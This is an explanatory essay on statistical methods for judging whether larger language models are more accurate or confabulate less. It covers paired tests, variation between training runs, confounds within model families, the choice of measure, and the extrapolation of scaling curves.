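The rise in accuracy with model size is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the results from Yeom and colleagues, accuracy rises with each increase in size across five Qwen models and four Llama models. If size had no effect, the chance of this happening in both series would be 1 in 2,880 (5! × 4!).

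The evidence on confabulation is much weaker. In Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench results, Qwen3's confabulation rate fell at each step from 1.7B to 14B and then rose at 32B. The five models form ten pairs, and the larger model has the lower rate in seven of them. If size had no effect, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 48% of the time. So the order of these five models doesn't establish an overall relation between size and confabulation.

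### Sampling error and paired tests

A model's score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. For an accuracy of p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The score will usually be within about two standard errors of the model's accuracy on an unlimited number of similar questions.

On the 3,000 questions Yeom and colleagues used, Llama 3B got 31.4% right and Llama 8B got 32.8%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.85 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, and the 95% interval around the 1.4-point gain runs from −1.0 to 3.8. So the test doesn't establish that the 8B model is more accurate. In both series, every other difference in accuracy between one model size and the next is at least three times its standard error.

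The scores are probably not independent, though, because the models seem to have answered the same questions. Some questions are easy for both models and some are too hard for both, and neither kind helps to tell the models apart. The usual paired test, from a 1947 paper by Quinn McNemar that Thakur and colleagues cite, uses only the questions on which exactly one model is right. If the 8B model alone is right on b questions and the 3B model alone on c, the test statistic is

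z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value above about 1.96 would be unlikely if the models were equally accurate. A gain of 1.4 points is 42 questions, so b − c is 42. The result then depends on how often the models disagree:

- If their successes were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on about 1,300 questions, giving a z of 1.2.
- With 600 such questions, z is 1.7.
- With 400, z is 2.1, and the same gain is statistically significant.

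The accuracy totals alone are not enough to tell which of these cases applies. If a study releases its question-by-question grades, readers can run the paired test, which can detect much smaller differences.

### Why more questions can't replace more models

With enough questions, a paired test could establish that this 8B model is more accurate than this 3B model, but not that 8B models are generally more accurate than 3B models, because training also involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Repeating the training with a different seed produces a somewhat different model.

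Suppose a model's accuracy varies across repeated training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two single models then has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, however long the test is. Sampling error from a 3,000-question test raises this to about 1.9 points, and using ten times as many questions would reduce it only to 1.5 points.

Few researchers have measured this variation, because it is expensive. *Pythia* (2023) trained each model once and estimated that using 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in computing. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training of the five smallest models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten runs each. The runs of each model differed only in their seeds.

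Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly stable, and larger models did better wherever the models beat random guessing. But two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, and both had spikes in their training error. With only one run per size, the largest model would have had a one-in-five chance of being an outlier.

Even runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only about 0.5 between runs of the same size. A paired test would therefore show many disagreements even between two models that differ only in their seed.

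The variation also appears in somewhat larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes three runs of a 3B model with and without an extra stage of training. Most effects of the extra stage had the same direction in every run, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Without the extra stage, grammar scores differed by up to 1.6 points between runs.

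Results can swing much more when a model either learns a task or doesn't. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition hundreds of times and tested them on numbers longer than those in the training data. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. A series with one run per size could therefore show either a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. On a counting task, average accuracy fell with size over part of the range, although the successful runs kept improving.

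Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in real language models. They reset the final layers of Qwen2.5 models 80 times and retrained them on news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, some of the 0.5B models scored close to zero because they never learned the answer format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. All the 1.5B models scored around 25% or higher. A comparison using one model of each size could have shown a large effect of size or almost none, depending on which 0.5B model was used.

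Abstention could behave the same way, since it also partly involves learning a form of reply. If so, the jump at Qwen3-32B might come from one unusual training run. This is a guess, because none of these studies measured abstention or factual recall in instruction-tuned models.

Adding models from other makers averages out some of this variation, but slowly. Thakur and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.21 between active parameters and correct abstention across 20 models with access to documents. To find the interval around a correlation r, convert it to

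½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models, and slightly more for a rank correlation. Converting the ends of that interval back gives a range from about −0.3 to 0.6. Larger models could therefore be a little worse at abstaining or a good deal better.

The correlation with accuracy was 0.60, with an interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. If the true correlation with abstention were 0.21, a study would need about 180 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. Even that number assumes the models are independent, but several of the 20 come from the same family and share much of their training.

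### What else changes with size

In most of the series that researchers use to study size, something else changes along with it.

| Study | Models | What changes besides size |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and Gonen | Qwen3, 1.7B to 32B | Post-training method, between 14B and 32B |
| Jung and Gonen | Llama 8B and 70B | Release, from 3.1 to 3.3 |
| Yeom and colleagues | Qwen, 0.8B to 72B | Release, from 3.5 to 2.5, and possibly compression |
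| Yeom and colleagues | Llama, 1B to 70B | Release and training method, between 3B and 8B |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, 1B to 27B | Amount of training text, from 2 trillion to 14 trillion tokens |

Qwen3's training method changes between the 14B and 32B models, exactly where confabulation jumps. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team gave its flagship models, including the 32B, four stages of post-training. The first two taught them to reason, the third taught them to answer with or without reasoning, and the fourth used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. The team instead trained the models from 0.6B to 14B by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. It first trained them on replies from larger models, then had them generate their own replies and adjusted their token probabilities towards those of the 32B or 235B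 model.

The full post-training is therefore an obvious possible cause of the jump, but the Qwen team's results complicate that explanation. In one of its internal tests, the model has to notice that a question is counterfactual and avoid making up an answer. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B scored 50.4 after the second stage, 61.3 after the third and 68.1 after the fourth. The last two stages thus seem to have reduced this kind of confabulation. The team gives no score from before the reasoning stages, so those stages could still have increased it. The 14B model also confabulated less than half as often as the 32B model in PhantomBench, which is odd because it learned to imitate the 32B or 235B model.

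The distilled models make a cleaner comparison on their own because they share a post-training method and, like all Qwen3 models, were trained on about 36 trillion tokens. In PhantomBench, confabulation falls with each increase in size across the four distilled models tested, a pattern with a one-in-12 chance of arising at random. But this trend may partly reflect how well each size imitates its teacher, so it may not apply to models trained without one.

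The two smallest Llama models also depend on larger ones. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made the 1B and 3B models by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B, then training what remained to match the token probabilities of the 8B and 70B models. The 3B model therefore started with some of what the 8B model had learned.

Llama 3B and 8B may have had nearly the same accuracy in Yeom and colleagues' test because Meta did not train the 3B model from scratch. A 3B model trained from scratch might have scored lower, so accuracy might not have levelled off between those sizes. The four Llama models are also less independent than the calculation of chance rankings assumes.

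Dasu and colleagues compressed only their smaller models, storing parameters in 4 bits each, and Yeom and colleagues may have done the same. Four bits allow only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. If compression makes models less accurate or changes how often they abstain, it causes part of the apparent effect of size in such a study.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models do share a recipe, but a pair can't show whether a difference between its members belongs to a trend.

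### How the choice of measure bends a trend

Suppose one model's wrong-answer rate falls from 90% to 80% and another's from 20% to 10%. Both fall by 10 points, but in relative terms the first falls by 11% and the second by half. A third measure is the odds of a wrong answer, which is its chance divided by the chance of any other outcome. The odds fall from 9 to 4 for the first model and from 0.25 to 0.11 for the second, a factor of 2.25 for both. A fall from 55% to 45% is also 10 points, but it reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

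Percentage points are the best guide to how many false answers a user will see. Odds are often more useful for rates near 0% or 100%, as with Chakrabarti's biographies. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of the odds, so that equal factors appear as equal distances. The choice of scale can also change the shape of a curve. For instance, Gemma 3's accuracy on SimpleQA rises by more points with each step up in model size, but its odds don't rise by a larger factor each time.

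| Step | Gain in points, per tenfold increase in size | Growth in the odds of a correct answer, per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1B to 4B | 3.0 | 2.8 times |
| 4B to 12B | 4.8 | 2.7 times |
| 12B to 27B | 10.5 | 4.2 times |

When scores are converted to odds, the first two steps up in model size bring almost equal proportional gains, and only the last brings a larger one. Much of the apparent acceleration in scores appears because the smallest models score so close to zero that even a large proportional gain adds few points.

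A test that is too hard can hide an effect of model size. On four of the harder tests that van der Wal and colleagues used, models of every size did no better than random guessing. A test that is too easy can also hide the effect, because models of every size score near the maximum.

Averages can also hide differences between parts of a test. Each Qwen3 average combines eight PhantomBench rates, and the 32B model did better than the 1.7B model on five of them and worse on three. On questions about where an invented entity was located, the 32B model's rate was 43%, compared with 33% for the 1.7B model. On questions about whether an invented term existed, its rate was 4%, compared with 17%. A study that used only one of these question types could have found the larger model better or worse, depending on the type it used.

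Some apparent jumps come from measures that make gradual change look sudden. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly in large models. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted such results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves.

Suppose an answer is correct only if the model gets five tokens in a row right, and its chance of getting each one right rises steadily with size. The chance of a correct answer is the fifth power of that chance:

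| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Equal increases in the first column produce larger and larger increases in the second, so models can seem to start giving a long name or an exact date correctly quite suddenly at a certain size.

Abstention can change even more abruptly if the software always picks the most likely token. A model that gives the start of "I don't know" a probability of 0.51 and the start of a wrong answer 0.49 will abstain every time, but if those probabilities swap, it will give the wrong answer every time. A larger model could therefore abstain far less often than a smaller one even if their probabilities differ only slightly. Researchers could detect this by recording the probability of abstaining as well as the reply.

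The choice of measure doesn't explain every sudden jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at different points in training. On MMLU, performance began to improve at the same point whether it was measured by accuracy or by the probability of the correct choice. Zhao and colleagues' two groups of runs also remained separate under a continuous measure. It is still worth checking a sudden change with a second measure before attributing it to model size.

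### Extrapolating beyond the largest model

A curve that fits a few models well may be a poor guide to larger ones. In the invented example below, four models have wrong-answer rates of 60%, 48%, 41% and 38%, and each model is four times larger than the one before. If k is the number of fourfold increases from 1B, two simple curves fit these results:

- One levels off: 35 + 25 × 0.5^k
- The other turns upwards: 60 − 14.5k + 2.5k²

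| Size | Observed | Curve that levels off | Curve that turns upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 60% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 4B | 48% | 47.5% | 48.0% |
| 16B | 41% | 41.3% | 41.0% |
| 64B | 38% | 38.1% | 39.0% |
| 256B | not tested | 36.6% | 42.0% |
| 1,024B | not tested | 35.8% | 50.0% |

Across the tested sizes, the two curves are never more than a point apart. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each observed rate is about 1.5 points, so the data can't rule out either curve. Extrapolated to 1,024B parameters, the curves differ by 14 points. The reversals in PhantomBench and the Inverse Scaling Prize show that an upward turn is a real possibility.

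Researchers face the same ambiguity when they predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. They usually fit a formula with five unknowns:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied a standard fitting method to four published data sets and then searched for other values of the unknowns that fitted at least as well. They compared the curves at up to 300 times the largest amount of computing in the data. To reach a given loss, some curves called for between 14 and 146 times as much computing as others that fitted equally well or better. Part of that spread came from the standard method missing the best fit, but better fitting doesn't always solve the problem. On an artificial data set, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of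 about 75.

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) fitted more than 1,000 scaling curves to data from 485 models. They call five models "a safe bet" for a reliable fit and recommend more where possible. Retraining the same model can change its loss by up to about 4%, so they don't expect predictions to be much more accurate than that. When the budget is limited, they advise training additional sizes instead of repeating runs, because each new size also uses a new seed.

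The advice to use five models suits someone predicting the loss of one large model, and loss changes far more smoothly than abstention does. Testing whether two sizes differ also requires repeated runs, to measure how much models of the same size vary. Choshen and colleagues also used many measurements from each training run, while studies of confabulation usually have only the finished model. Five sizes are therefore better seen as a minimum for studying wrong answers.

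Even predictions of loss can fail when they extrapolate to a much larger model. Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of Meta's OPT-175B from a single smaller OPT model, using the effect of size estimated from other model families. Their predictions were off by 15% when they started from a 30B model and by 37% when they started from one of about 9B.

The best check is to fit a curve to every model except the largest and see whether it predicts the largest model's result, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends. The book also cautions that a good fit does not identify the cause of a trend. In the Qwen3 series, for instance, a curve could fit all five sizes perfectly without separating the effect of size from that of the change in post-training.

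### A study that could isolate size

A decisive study would train its own models on one data set with one recipe. It would need at least five sizes and preferably six, for example from 0.1B to about 100B parameters, with each model four times the size of the last. Every model would see the same text the same number of times, and none would learn from a larger one. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of research on predicting performance from size, has a checklist of what to report, including the number and sizes of the models, whether any data repeats, and which parameters count towards size.

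When models are trained on the same amount of text, training compute is roughly proportional to model size, so the largest of these six models accounts for about 75% of the total. Training each of the four smallest models five times instead of once would add only about 25%. That would show how much the smaller models vary between runs, but not how much the largest does. The outliers in van der Wal and colleagues' study were at their largest size, so it would be worth repeating the largest model at least once, even though that would add another 75%.

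Post-training is harder to keep the same across model sizes. Developers may want to teach every model to say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. If they use identical examples at every size, some examples will teach small models to answer questions they can't answer, or large ones to decline questions they can. If they instead match the examples to what each model knows, the training data will differ between sizes, although the rule is the same. A thorough study would try both approaches and repeat each with several random seeds. It would also compare training that rewards only accuracy with training that penalises errors, since there are theoretical reasons to expect different trends from the two.

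All the models would then answer the same questions, under a prompt that explicitly allows abstention. The researchers would count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and release the grade for every question so that others could run paired tests. They would also ask the refused questions again with abstention forbidden, as Pan and colleagues did. Because they would know exactly what was in the training data, they could divide the questions by how often each fact appeared there, and include questions about facts that never appeared and subjects that don't exist. They would choose their main measure before seeing results, and predict the largest model's score from the other models' scores before testing it.

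A cheaper version of this study could use the existing Pythia models. All ten sizes, up to 12B parameters, were trained on the same text, and van der Wal and colleagues have released repeated training runs of the five smallest. Researchers could give every model the same instruction tuning, several times each, and test them on facts common enough for the smaller models to know. This would separate the effect of size from the training differences that affect most current comparisons, but it could not show whether the trend continues above 12B.
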